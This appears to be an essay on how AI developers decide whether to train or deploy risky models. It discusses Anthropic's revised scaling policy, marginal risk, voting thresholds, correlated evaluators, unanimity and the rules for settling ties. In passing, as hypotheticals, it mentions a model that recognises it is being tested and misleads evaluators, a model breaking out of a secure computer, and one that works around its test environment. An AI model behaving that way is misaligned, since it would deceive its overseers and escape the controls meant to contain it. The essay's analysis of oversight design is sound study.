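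Meeting the threshold triggers a list of company plans, including ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of AI development, and systematic tests of how the models behave. It does not oblige Anthropic to stop, and it does not pass the decision to the board. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of its policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish news story.

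### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a company adds to what its competitors already impose. Suppose a new model could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack, but a rival already sells a model that is just as useful to an attacker. The new model's marginal risk is low, even though its absolute risk is high, because withholding it would prevent few attacks.

When Anthropic considers the risk from the whole industry high, its policy allows it to justify going ahead partly on the grounds that its own contribution to that risk is small. The Risk Report must then compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what Anthropic has done to warn the public and press for regulation. If the argument plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the Trust must both approve the report.

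Who decides therefore depends on whether marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision or only "partly" supports it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, described the February version as requiring board and Trust approval when a decision rested partly on marginal risk. Under the July text, partial reliance triggers only the extra analysis. The policy does not specify who judges whether the role is major, though interpreting the policy is one of the RSO's duties. An RSO who thought the benefits would justify the risk even without considering marginal risk could conclude that the board's approval was unnecessary.

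A larger problem is that every company can make the same argument at once. In a hypothetical case, three companies with equally good models are each deciding whether to train a more dangerous successor. If all three go ahead, the chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent. If only two do, it is 9 per cent, because one fewer model makes little difference to an attacker or to the pace of the race. If none does, it is zero.

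Each company can truthfully say that it adds only one percentage point of risk, and may believe that its safety research is worth more than that, so all three go ahead. Together they impose a risk of ten points but account for only three, and no company takes responsibility for the other seven. Each company's arithmetic is correct, but each treats the others' decisions as fixed when the others are relying on the same reasoning.

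A board that checks only its own company's calculation would not find a mistake. It would also have to ask whether refusing could change what competitors do, for example by prompting regulation or giving their safety staff a stronger case. The required account of Anthropic's efforts to influence governments may help, since reading it would at least remind the board that competitors' behaviour can change.

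Anthropic has also promised to set the argument aside and delay in two situations. If it is about to have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case and its own safeguards fall short of theirs. Both promises depend on knowing a great deal about other companies. One careless competitor would release Anthropic from the second promise. Two careful companies that could not verify each other's safeguards might also both go ahead.

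### The earlier commitment to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's written policy was stricter. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels". The original 2023 policy explicitly stated that this could mean temporarily pausing training, in a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. If the company could not build the required safeguards in time, it was supposed to stop the work, whatever its executives thought of the benefits.

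The commitment had an exception, which Williams and Freund trace to a footnote. At first it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy widened it to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass the same danger threshold without equivalent protection. Many people had nevertheless understood the promise to pause as binding, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

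Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives several reasons for dropping it. The thresholds were harder to judge than the company had expected. For example, its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Governments had done less than it had hoped. A single company might not be able to achieve some of the safeguards that later models would need, such as protection against the most capable state hackers. And if Anthropic paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace.

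Another argument for the change is that the old rule discouraged honesty, because a company that has to stop when it declares a threshold crossed has a reason not to declare it. Williams and Freund were rather negative about the change at first but came to see some merit in it, partly for this reason. They thought Anthropic was unlikely to have paused anyway, and preferred an open admission to a promise it would not keep. They also valued the new Risk Reports for covering internal models. In November, Anthropic declared the research threshold met, which gives the argument about honesty some support, since the new policy did not require the company to stop.

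They worried most that Anthropic would become more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have caused a scandal, whereas publishing a report that admits to high risk and justifies going ahead might not. They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules. They suggested that Anthropic could have kept some firm commitments with little downside, such as requiring the board to approve deployment of any model above a certain level of capability.

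Other critics objected that people had relied on the old promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credited the company with announcing the change in advance but argued that breaking such promises would make future agreements between AI companies and governments harder. In a second post, he counted the new approval points among the most important commitments, but thought everything depended on trusting Anthropic because it could change the document at any time. The board's approval limits that freedom, but this check is internal to the company.

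Anthropic faced the criticism again as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Zinner notes that in its 10 November filing, the company warned that as Claude speeds up the company's work, staff may lose sight of processes that people would then struggle to understand and control. According to Techkoll, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, and its chair, Max Tegmark, criticised Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself.

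Amodei had already answered similar criticism from Nathan Calvin of Encode AI. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei pointed to sacrifices the company had made for safety, including delaying Mythos and supporting California's SB 53. Those choices are evidence of what Anthropic's present leaders are willing to do, but they do not replace a rule that would bind less willing leaders.

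### The delay and the 14-day wait

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that, according to Amodei, no incident had prompted the delay and the company would extend it if it was not satisfied with its safety progress by January. Amodei considers six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

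Anthropic used the delay to move dozens of technical staff to security, monitoring and alignment, and was moving over 100 more, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. The policy had not required Anthropic to wait, so the decision shows that the company can pause without a binding commitment, at least when its chief executive is in favour.

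Mowshowitz was less reassured by Amodei's statement, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz found no explanation of how the company would notice this. A similar question arises in January, when someone has to decide whether progress on safety is good enough. Under the policy, Amodei and the RSO would normally make that decision.

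Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future models, The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reported. In his essay, Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days and said Anthropic might lengthen its own wait over time.

A fixed wait makes delay the default. In the example of the research model whose evaluators disagree, those who wanted more time would ordinarily have to persuade an executive to hold it back. With a waiting period, the research teams can't use the model for the first two weeks, even if nobody has found anything wrong with it. The wait applies without a vote, whether or not the evaluators agree. After two weeks, however, the evaluators who wanted a month still disagree with the others, and someone has to decide whether to hold the model back longer.

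The 14-day wait also slows development only slightly at present, but it would have a larger effect if AI sped up research, which is the scenario that worries Anthropic most. If it takes 12 weeks to build a successor with a new model's help, the wait lengthens the cycle by a sixth. If AI cuts those 12 weeks to two, the same wait doubles the cycle. Even if research took no time, the wait would limit a chain of models, each helping to build the next, to 26 generations a year. A 90-day wait would limit it to four.

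Much depends on what counts as a new frontier model. Companies update their internal models constantly, and a researcher might describe a large improvement as a new version of an old model. Whoever rules on such cases can effectively shorten the wait.

The reports of the announcement do not identify anyone with the power to lift the wait. The July version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy does not include a waiting period, and Amodei wrote that the company hoped to formalise its voluntary steps "over time". Until it does, the executives who introduced the wait could presumably shorten or waive it. If Anthropic added the wait to the policy, removing it would require the board's approval.

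### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Four other large developers have published frameworks that describe their decision-makers in less detail. The table covers the 2025 versions: Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* and xAI's *Risk Management Framework*. The companies can revise these documents at any time, so later versions may differ.

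| Company | Who decides | Power | Decisions covered | Rule for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | "The appropriate governance function" | Judges whether the safety case is adequate | Release, and large internal deployments of models that reach the AI research threshold | None |
| Meta | Senior decision-makers, not named | Review the risk assessment and decide whether to proceed | Release at "high" risk; development at "critical" risk | None |
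| Microsoft | Executive officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | Make the final decision | Deployment; the company also promises to pause development if it cannot sufficiently reduce a risk | None |
| xAI | Staff responsible for particular risks; no final decision-maker named | Manage their assigned risks; the company may shut down a system | Deployment and systems in use | None |

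Microsoft's framework is the most specific about who gives final approval, but the officers can delegate it, and the framework doesn't make clear whether all of them must agree. Meta's has the clearest rule for development, a promise to stop work on a model that reaches its critical level. An outsider can learn little from that promise about who would order the stop, or whether Meta's chief executive could reverse it. None of the four frameworks gives the board a vote on a particular model.

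Meta and Microsoft also consider marginal risk earlier than Anthropic does. Meta's critical level applies to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, and Microsoft considers how much a model adds to the tools people already have. A new model may therefore receive a lower risk rating if a competitor has already released something equally dangerous. Meta or Microsoft could settle that argument in the assessment, before the senior decision-makers see the case, whereas Anthropic would have to make it openly in a Risk Report and might need the approval of the board and the Trust.

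## How many votes it should take to proceed

Anthropic requires two approvals for an ordinary Risk Report and four when marginal risk plays a major role. OpenAI has not published what majority its Safety and Security Committee needs to halt a model. Economists and political theorists have studied when a group should require more than a simple majority. The answer depends mostly on how much worse a wrong approval would be than a wrong refusal, and on whether the members judge independently.

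### When the risk is worth taking

Suppose a company is deciding whether to start a training run. A successful run brings a benefit B, a disaster causes a loss L, and refusing has a value of 0. If the chance of disaster is p, going ahead has an expected value of (1 − p)B − pL, which is positive only if p is below B/(B + L).

If a disaster would do 50 times as much harm as success would do good (B = 1 and L = 50), the limit is 1/51, or just under 2 per cent. At a 1 per cent chance of disaster, the run is worth 0.99 − 0.50 = 0.49. At 3 per cent it is worth 0.97 − 1.50 = −0.53, so the company should refuse, even though the run would probably go well.

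The limit is lower if the company can wait instead of refusing outright. Suppose another month of testing would show for certain whether the run was safe, but the delay would lose a tenth of the benefit. Starting immediately gains only that tenth compared with waiting, so it makes sense only if p is below 0.1/50.1, or 0.2 per cent. Evaluators who ask for more time can therefore be right even if they think the risk is only 1 per cent.

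### Five members and three rules

Suppose that 10 per cent of projects like this one are unsafe. Approving them all would be worth −4.1 per project, so a company that can't tell safe projects from unsafe ones should reject them all. The company sets up a committee of five to help it distinguish them. Each member examines the project independently and approves a safe one with probability 0.8 and an unsafe one with probability 0.3.

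| Votes needed | Chance of approving a safe project | Chance of approving an unsafe project | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 0.942 | 0.163 | 0.03 |
| Four of five | 0.737 | 0.031 | 0.51 |
| All five | 0.328 | 0.002 | 0.28 |

The value of requiring four votes out of five is 0.9 × 0.737 × 1 for the safe projects, minus 0.1 × 0.031 × 50 for the unsafe ones. A simple majority is barely better than refusing everything, because the harm from the few unsafe projects it allows is almost as large as the benefit from all the safe ones. Unanimity prevents nearly every disaster but also blocks two-thirds of the safe projects.

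The company should require four votes out of five to proceed. Before the vote, the odds that the project is unsafe are 1 to 9. Each approval multiplies those odds by 0.3/0.8, and each refusal multiplies them by 0.7/0.2. After a three-two vote in favour, the chance of disaster is still 6.7 per cent, well above the limit of 2 per cent. After a four-one vote it is 0.8 per cent, so the company should go ahead. A company that requires unanimity gives up every project approved four to one, although those projects are worth the risk.

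The company should require more votes when the possible disaster is larger. With the same five members, a simple majority is best if L is between about 1.5 and 14 times B, four votes are best up to about 130 times, and unanimity is best up to about 1,200 times. Above that, the company should refuse even if all five approve, because the committee isn't accurate enough to justify the risk.

Choosing the voting rule that is right most often would be a mistake in this example. The committee reaches the correct answer 93 per cent of the time under majority rule, 76 per cent when four of five votes are needed to proceed, and 39 per cent under unanimity. But most of the extra mistakes under the stricter rules are false refusals, which do little harm here.

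### Condorcet's theorem, hierarchies and polyarchies

The best-known argument for trusting a majority gives all mistakes equal weight. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved that if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority is more likely to be right the more voters there are, and almost certain to be right with enough of them. If each voter is right 70 per cent of the time, the majority of a group of three is right 78 per cent of the time, and the majority of a group of five 84 per cent.

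These figures are averages over all possible votes, and a close vote deserves less confidence. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the example of 14 advisers who are each right 70 per cent of the time. Their majority is right about 94 per cent of the time overall, but only 84.5 per cent of the time when they split eight to six. Only the margin matters in this model, so an eight-to-six vote is as strong as the evidence from two advisers who agree.

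Condorcet's theorem assumes majority rule and addresses how large the group should be. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) asked how many votes a group should require when its two kinds of mistake do different amounts of harm. They compare the expected loss from bad projects with the expected gain from good ones. In the five-member committee, which is an instance of their model, the loss is 5 and the gain is 0.9. If the loss and gain are equal, and members are equally prone to both mistakes, a simple majority is best. A committee should require more than a simple majority if the expected loss is larger and its members are more likely to approve a bad project than to reject a good one.

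A larger committee should also require more votes, though not one more for each new member. In cases like this one, a committee with better judgement should require fewer. If each of the five members approved 90 per cent of safe projects and only 10 per cent of unsafe ones, a simple majority would be the best rule and would be worth 0.85. The company would gain more from improving its evaluators that much than from any change to the voting rule.

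Sah and Stiglitz contrast committees with hierarchies and polyarchies. In a hierarchy, a project needs approval at each level, starting from the lowest. It passes exactly when it would pass under unanimity, but the first refusal ends the process, so the higher levels don't have to review it. In a polyarchy, any one member can approve a project alone. If any of the five could do so here, 83 per cent of unsafe projects would go ahead.

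Anthropic's sign-off procedure resembles a hierarchy. We can roughly compare the two by treating each person or body that must approve as one independent member with the abilities above. Two approvals then have a value of 0.13, four have a value of 0.33, and five have a value of 0.28. On these numbers, Anthropic is right to ask for more approvals in its riskiest cases, but adding approvals soon stops helping.

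### When members share the same evidence

The assumption that members judge independently is the least likely to hold inside a company. If all five rely on the same evaluation and always vote the same way, the committee approves 80 per cent of safe projects and 30 per cent of unsafe ones, however many votes are required. Its expected value is −0.78, so the company would do better to refuse everything. One member's approval lowers the chance of disaster from 10 per cent to 4 per cent, and the other four identical votes don't lower it further.

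Partial dependence can also eliminate the benefit of the four-of-five rule. This happens if the members vote identically in about 40 per cent of cases and independently in the rest.

A secret ballot does not stop voters from making the same mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters who never influence one another can still err in the same way because they have seen the same evidence or learned the same methods. When the shared evidence is misleading, a larger group is more likely to reach the wrong answer, so even a very large group is only about as reliable as its evidence.

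Statisticians measure the loss from correlation by converting n correlated voters into an equivalent number of independent ones. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the formula as n/(1 + (n − 1)γ), where γ is the correlation between voters. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are equivalent to about ten independent ones. At 0.4, a committee of five is equivalent to about two.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how independent the judgments of AI models are, which matters because companies increasingly use them as reviewers. Nine models from seven developers judged, for example, whether one sentence followed from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. Together, the nine models were worth only about two independent judges. On one set of 1,000 questions, all nine were wrong 51 times, which would almost never happen with independent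 judges. Their unanimous answers were right 91 per cent of the time, compared with the 99.99 per cent expected if they were independent. Human annotators were more independent, scoring four to six on the same measure. Judging sentences is very different from judging whether a model is dangerous, but a company that asks several models to review a risk assessment has little reason to treat their agreement as several separate opinions.

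Giving members different evidence would help. A fifth member who runs new tests usually adds more than one who rereads the existing report. But new tests can share a weakness too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a patient whose physiology makes every test for a virus unreliable. A model that recognises when it is being tested could mislead every evaluator in the same way.

Dependence can even make a unanimous approval less reassuring than a divided one. *When Consensus Acquits* considers panels that somebody may have captured, for instance through bribery or pressure. It discusses the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which acquitted a defendant if every judge voted to convict. Similarly, suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that management has pressured all five committee members into approving anything. A five-nil vote then leaves a 2.8 per cent chance of disaster,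 which is above the limit. A four-one vote leaves a 0.8 per cent chance, because the refusal shows that at least one member felt free to object.

### Voting against one's own judgement

So far each member has voted according to their own evidence, but under unanimity even a conscientious member may have a reason not to. Suppose one of the five has seen a worrying test result. Their refusal changes the outcome only if the other four approve. But if four competent colleagues approve, they have probably seen reassuring results, which together outweigh one warning. The member therefore votes to approve. If other members with warnings reason the same way, the committee can approve a project that several of them had grounds to refuse.

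In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) analyzed juries that must be unanimous to convict. Convicting an innocent defendant corresponds to approving an unsafe project. A juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others vote to convict, which gives the juror a reason to discount their own evidence of innocence. But if every juror always did this, the votes to convict would carry no information. In equilibrium, where no juror can do better by changing strategy alone, jurors whose evidence points to innocence vote to convict some of the time. Feddersen and Pesendorfer found that unanimity could make it common both to convict the innocent and to acquit the guilty.

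Suppose a committee has five members who are each right 70 per cent of the time, safe and unsafe projects are equally common, and approving an unsafe project is as bad as rejecting a safe one. Under majority rule, members do best by voting on their own evidence, and the committee approves 16 per cent of unsafe projects and 84 per cent of safe ones. Under unanimity, a member whose evidence suggests a project is unsafe still votes to approve it 58 per cent of the time. The committee then does worse on both counts, approving 18 per cent of unsafe projects and 51 per cent of safe ones.

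The result is less alarming if a disaster is much worse than a refusal. In the original five-member example, where L is 50, a member with a warning would ignore it only about 13 per cent of the time under unanimity. False approvals would rise from 0.24 to 0.95 per cent of unsafe projects, but would still be rarer than under the four-of-five rule. The advantage of the four-of-five rule is that no member has a reason to vote against the evidence. One member's refusal changes the outcome only if the other four have split three to one in favour. In that case, with the member's own warning added, the chance of disaster is 6.7 per cent, which is high enough that refusing is correct.

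Feddersen and Pesendorfer assume that jurors want the same outcome, have independent evidence, reason carefully about when their vote would matter, and vote at the same time without talking first. Coughlan (2000), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, replied that real juries talk and that a jury that can't agree produces a mistrial, not an acquittal. When the model includes those features, unanimity can work well. Members who report their test results to one another no longer have to guess what the others have seen, although discussion can distort votes in other ways.

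Experiments provide good evidence that some people do vote this way. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) gave groups of three or six people private clues and had them vote under majority or unanimity rule. Under unanimity, many voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their own clue pointed to innocence. But the groups still made fewer false convictions under unanimity than under majority rule, which contradicted the theory's most striking prediction. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* later tested larger juries and a higher standard of proof, and found less strategic voting than the theory predicts. In *Jury Voting without Objective Probability*, Li and Suzuki (2015) found strategic voting even when they didn't tell voters how reliable the clues were, which is closer to a safety committee's position.

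Another rule avoids much of the problem by letting members express a doubt without blocking the project. In *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory*, Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2016) tested a system in which each member could approve, refuse or veto. A proposal passed if a majority approved and nobody vetoed it. When warnings and reassurances were equally informative, groups with this rule made about a third as many mistakes as groups that needed unanimity, mainly because they rejected fewer good proposals. When a warning was much stronger evidence than a reassurance, the veto rule and unanimity did about equally well, and both did far better than a plain majority.

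Warnings about AI models may often be of the stronger kind. Good behaviour in a test is only mildly reassuring, but a model breaking out of a secure computer is strong evidence of danger. Suppose such a warning were 100 times as likely from an unsafe project as from a safe one. Four approvals and one refusal would then leave an 18 per cent chance of disaster, so one refusal should be enough to stop the work. A company could use the four-of-five rule for ordinary doubts and add a veto for findings like this.

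Members would have to understand which option to use. Bouton and colleagues found that groups voted quite differently when only the names of the options changed. If a company labelled its veto simply "no", members with mild doubts might use it.

### Several companies, each free to go ahead

Even if every company chooses the right rule for its own committee, the industry may still go ahead too readily. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group in which any member can alone take an action that affects everyone. All the members want what is best for everyone, but they estimate the action's value differently. The action goes ahead if even one estimate is favourable, so the most optimistic member decides.

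In their model, each estimate equals the action's true value plus a random error that is equally likely to be positive or negative. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, a single decision-maker wrongly goes ahead 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one goes ahead is about half with four decision-makers and 58 per cent with five. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares this to an auction, where the winner may have overpaid, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

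Suppose five AI companies are each considering the same dangerous project, and each has its own independent committee, like the five-member one above, that requires four votes to proceed. An unsafe project would get past any one committee 3.1 per cent of the time, but past at least one of the five 14 per cent of the time. If the benefit and the disaster are the same whether one company goes ahead or several do, the industry's expected value is 0.18. It would be 0.72 if every company required unanimity. A company with four such rivals should therefore require all five votes, even though it should require only four if it were the only company considering the project.

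The curse arises even among companies that don't care about winning, though commercial rivalry would make matters worse. Shared evidence would weaken the curse, because companies that make the same estimate behave more like a single decision-maker.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. Decision-makers could share their evidence, or each could demand a more favourable estimate before acting. In a version of their model where true values also vary with a standard deviation of 1, four decision-makers should each act only if their estimate is at least 1, rather than anything above zero. Decision-makers could also agree to accept a majority vote or to let one person decide for everyone. Biologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until a conference at Asilomar the following February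 had agreed on safety guidelines. Companies have to know who else faces the same decision before they can share evidence or hold a vote, and a vote works only if everybody accepts the result. A company can demand a more favourable estimate on its own, with only a rough idea of how many others could act.

One objection to deferring to the group is that people who acted alone against the views of their peers have often done good, as Daniel Ellsberg did when he leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. Bostrom and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites their admission in making the same criticism. They reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that a bias towards it was useful. Neither reply shows that deferring to the group would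 have been better on the whole. But the objection is weaker when a possible disaster would outweigh many successes, because a good average record is then not very reassuring.

The same problem appears in reverse when any one member can block an action. The most pessimistic member then decides, and a group of five will stop a project with a true value of +1 just as often as at least one of five companies will go ahead with a project worth −1. Bostrom and colleagues mention the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto most resolutions. Inside a company, giving every member of a safety committee a veto makes false refusals common for the same reason. How serious a fault this is depends on how much is lost through those refusals, and they are worth accepting if L is large enough.

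### Disagreements about values

Condorcet's theorem and the model of Sah and Stiglitz both assume that members want the same thing and disagree only about the facts. But members of a safety committee may agree on the chance of disaster and still disagree about how bad it would be or how much the benefits matter, and they can't resolve that disagreement by running more tests.

The number of votes required to proceed determines whose values decide the outcome. Suppose all five members put the chance of disaster at 2 per cent, but they think a disaster would be 10, 20, 40, 100 and 1,000 times as bad as success would be good. The highest risks they would accept are then about 9, 5, 2.4, 1 and 0.1 per cent respectively. Three members vote to approve and two to refuse, though none of them is mistaken about the facts. A majority would accept a risk of up to 2.4 per cent, the third member's limit.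 If four votes were required, the limit would be 1 per cent, and if all five were required, it would be 0.1 per cent.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a jury theorem can apply to moral questions if they have answers that don't depend on the vote, but philosophers disagree about whether they do. Anyone who doubts that they do needs another reason to prefer one voting rule over another, such as fairness. Knut Wicksell, and later James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, defended unanimity on the grounds that, when people know what they want, a proposal that needs everyone's consent passes only if it makes nobody worse off. But unanimity would not protect most of the people an AI disaster would harm, because they have no vote.

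A company can at least separate disagreements about the chance of disaster from disagreements about how much risk is acceptable. Its evaluators could estimate the chance, while its board decides the acceptable level in advance. OpenAI's rule that committee members may consider only the mission also narrows the range of values they can apply.

However, voting on separate questions can change the result. Suppose a committee of three agrees to delay a model only if it is capable of serious cyberattacks and its safeguards are too weak. One member believes both, another believes only that the model is capable, and the third believes only that the safeguards are too weak. If they vote directly on a delay, they reject it two to one, but if they vote on each question separately, each gets two yes votes and the committee delays the model. The more reliable method depends on whether the members are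 better at judging the separate questions or the overall decision. Specialist evaluators are probably better at judging the separate questions.

Who should have a vote is also a question of values. Bostrom and colleagues discuss limiting the vote to those capable of taking the action, which has the advantage that they are often easy to identify. But that leaves out everyone else the action would affect, as well as anyone who chose not to develop the ability because the action seemed too dangerous. A vote among the companies building the most capable models would exclude any developer that had stopped for safety reasons, so the remaining voters would be more inclined to go ahead.

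## What happens when the decision-makers cannot agree

Even a well-chosen voting rule can leave a board without a decision. Suppose six directors are deciding whether to stop a training run after evaluators found that a saved version of the model sometimes works around the limits of its test environment. Three directors want to stop the run, and the other three think the finding is harmless. Whether the run continues depends on the default outcome, which is what happens if the board reaches no decision.

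As with the committee of four described earlier, a tied vote stops the run if each stage needs approval, but lets it continue if stopping needs a majority.

### What counts as the status quo

Many people would say that a tie should preserve the status quo, which here could mean either continuing to train or stopping. The company could continue because the computers are already running, or stop so that its most capable model remains the one it has today.

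Going back to the board's last valid decision doesn't always resolve the disagreement. If the directors approved the whole training run in October, that approval still stands, but if they approved only the first six weeks, it has expired. Two companies with identical voting rules could therefore have opposite defaults, one continuing the run and the other stopping it, because one worded its October minutes more broadly.

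If a training run continues while the directors spend two weeks discussing it, those who favour it get two more weeks of training, and the model may be more capable by the next vote.

The better default depends on how much harm each mistake would do. In the earlier example of a committee whose members judge independently, 10 per cent of projects were unsafe and a disaster would do 50 times as much harm as success would do good. If six such members split three to three, the chance of disaster is 20 per cent, double the starting figure, because a refusal in that example is stronger evidence than an approval. The highest acceptable risk was just under 2 per cent, so a tie should stop the run. If a disaster would do only as much harm as success would do good, the limit would be 50 per cent and a tie should let the run continue.

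### Why the side favoured by the default can wait

A default also affects how people bargain. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) studied votes in which one group, the agenda setter, alone decides what to propose. Voters can only accept the proposal or reject it and get the default. They will accept a proposal they dislike if the default is worse, so a bad default gives the setter more power.

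Suppose any plan for the training run needs four of the six votes. Two directors want no pause, two want a four-week pause, and two want 12 weeks. Each director prefers plans closer to the pause they want, and accepts any plan they like at least as much as the default. The table shows the plan that would pass if only one side could draft proposals.

| What happens if no plan passes | Research side drafts the plan | Safety side drafts the plan |
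|---|---|---|
| The run continues | No pause | 8-week pause |
| The run pauses for 6 weeks | 2-week pause | 6-week pause |
| The run pauses for 12 weeks | No pause | 12-week pause |

When the run continues by default and the research side controls the proposals, that side already has what it wants and has no reason to offer even a short pause. The same is true of the safety side when it controls the proposals and the default is a 12-week pause. In both cases a majority would prefer a four-week pause, but the side that can propose one does not want it.

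A strict default can also leave the people who asked for it with a shorter pause than a moderate default would. If the two directors in the middle want a four-week pause and the default is 12 weeks, the research side can draft a plan with no pause at all. The two directors accept it, because no pause is four weeks away from what they want and 12 weeks is eight away. With a default of six weeks, the research side would have had to offer a pause of at least two weeks.

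Romer and Rosenthal made a similar point about "sunset" laws, under which a government programme ends unless legislators renew it. These laws are meant to control spending, but if nobody is willing to let the programme end, the agency that runs it can demand a larger budget. A company could have the same problem if every approval of a training run expires after a few weeks. If stopping would waste a huge investment, executives could present only one plan, with weak safeguards, and tell the board that the alternative is to lose the run.

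School budgets in Oregon provide good evidence for this effect. Voters had to approve school spending above a legal limit, and in many districts the fallback if they refused was very low or zero. From 1987 to 1990, a new rule set the fallback at the previous year's spending or higher. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter*, found that the rule sharply reduced school officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

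The 1978 model has only one vote, and the setter knows exactly what everyone wants. Directors can usually talk, propose amendments and vote again, and repeated votes can give whoever drafts the plans more power. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models a setter who can keep making proposals and adapt each one to the result of the last vote. If there are enough ways to vary a proposal, the setter gets their favourite outcome whatever the original default was. A board that wants its default to matter should therefore let both sides put plans to a vote.

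### How other institutions settle ties

The United States International Trade Commission has six members, with no more than three from one political party. One of its jobs is to decide whether unfairly cheap or subsidised imports are harming an American industry. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 19—Customs Duties § 1677*, an evenly divided vote in such a case counts as a finding of harm, which favours the industry that asked for protection.

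A change in membership can change the result even when nobody changes their mind. The Commission had decided that imports of Swedish steel tubes were not harming American producers. It later had to reconsider, after two commissioners had left and one had joined. According to *Trent Tube Division Crucible Materials Corporation v. Avesta Sandvik Tube Ab*, the three who remained kept their original views, but the newcomer voted that the imports were harmful. That made the vote two to two, and the tie reversed the Commission's decision.

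Under the U.S. Code's *Organization of Commission*, the same Commission follows different rules for other decisions. If it ties on whether a surge of imports is seriously injuring an industry, the president can treat either side's vote as the Commission's decision. *Corus Group v. International Trade Commission* concerned a tie over steel that went to the president. Half the votes are enough to open an investigation. An investigation costs little compared with a tariff and can end without one, so it makes sense to require less agreement. An AI company could similarly let half its board order a test but require a majority to resume the run.

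The Federal Election Commission, which enforces American campaign finance law, has six members, with no more than three from any one party. The U.S. Code's *Federal Election Commission* section requires four votes to open an investigation, bring a lawsuit, make a rule or issue formal advice, so neither party can use the Commission against the other without at least one vote from outside the party. When the vote is tied, the Commission cannot act, which favours whoever is under suspicion.

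Empty seats have the same effect. The Commission has lacked the four members it needs for a quorum since May 2025. CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the law* (2026) reported in October that the Commission's backlog of enforcement cases had grown from 154 to 307 in a year. Adav Noti, a former lawyer for the Commission, said the lack of enforcement had led to "more boundary-pushing than we would otherwise see". The vacancies had lasted 19 months by December, according to the New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Federal Campaign Watchdog Hobbled as 2028 Race Looms* (2026). President Trump nominated two people in February. Confirming both would restore the quorum, but with exactly four members, the Commission could act only if they all agreed.

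A safety committee that can act only by voting to stop work has the same weakness. Whoever appoints its members could disable it by leaving some seats empty. If work needed the committee's approval to go ahead, the company would have a reason to fill the seats quickly.

When the US Supreme Court divides equally, the lower court's judgment stands. This happened in May 2025 in *Oklahoma Statewide Charter School Board v. Drummond* (2025). One of the nine justices took no part, and the other eight split evenly over whether Oklahoma could fund a religious charter school. Oklahoma's highest court had ruled against the school, so that ruling remained in force. The Congressional Research Service's *Religious Charter Schools Remain Unlawful in Oklahoma After Supreme Court Judgment* (2025) notes that the Court did not resolve the constitutional questions. Under this kind of rule, the first person to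 decide has a large advantage. For example, if a company's chief executive approves a training run and the board then ties, the run goes ahead.

The Speaker of the British House of Commons votes only to break a tie, and by convention does not vote according to personal opinion. The convention is known as Speaker Denison's rule, after John Evelyn Denison, Speaker from 1857 to 1872. According to the Parliament of Australia's *The Speaker's vote*, the Speaker votes for further discussion where possible. Otherwise, the Speaker votes so that no decision passes without a majority, and a tied amendment leaves the bill unchanged.

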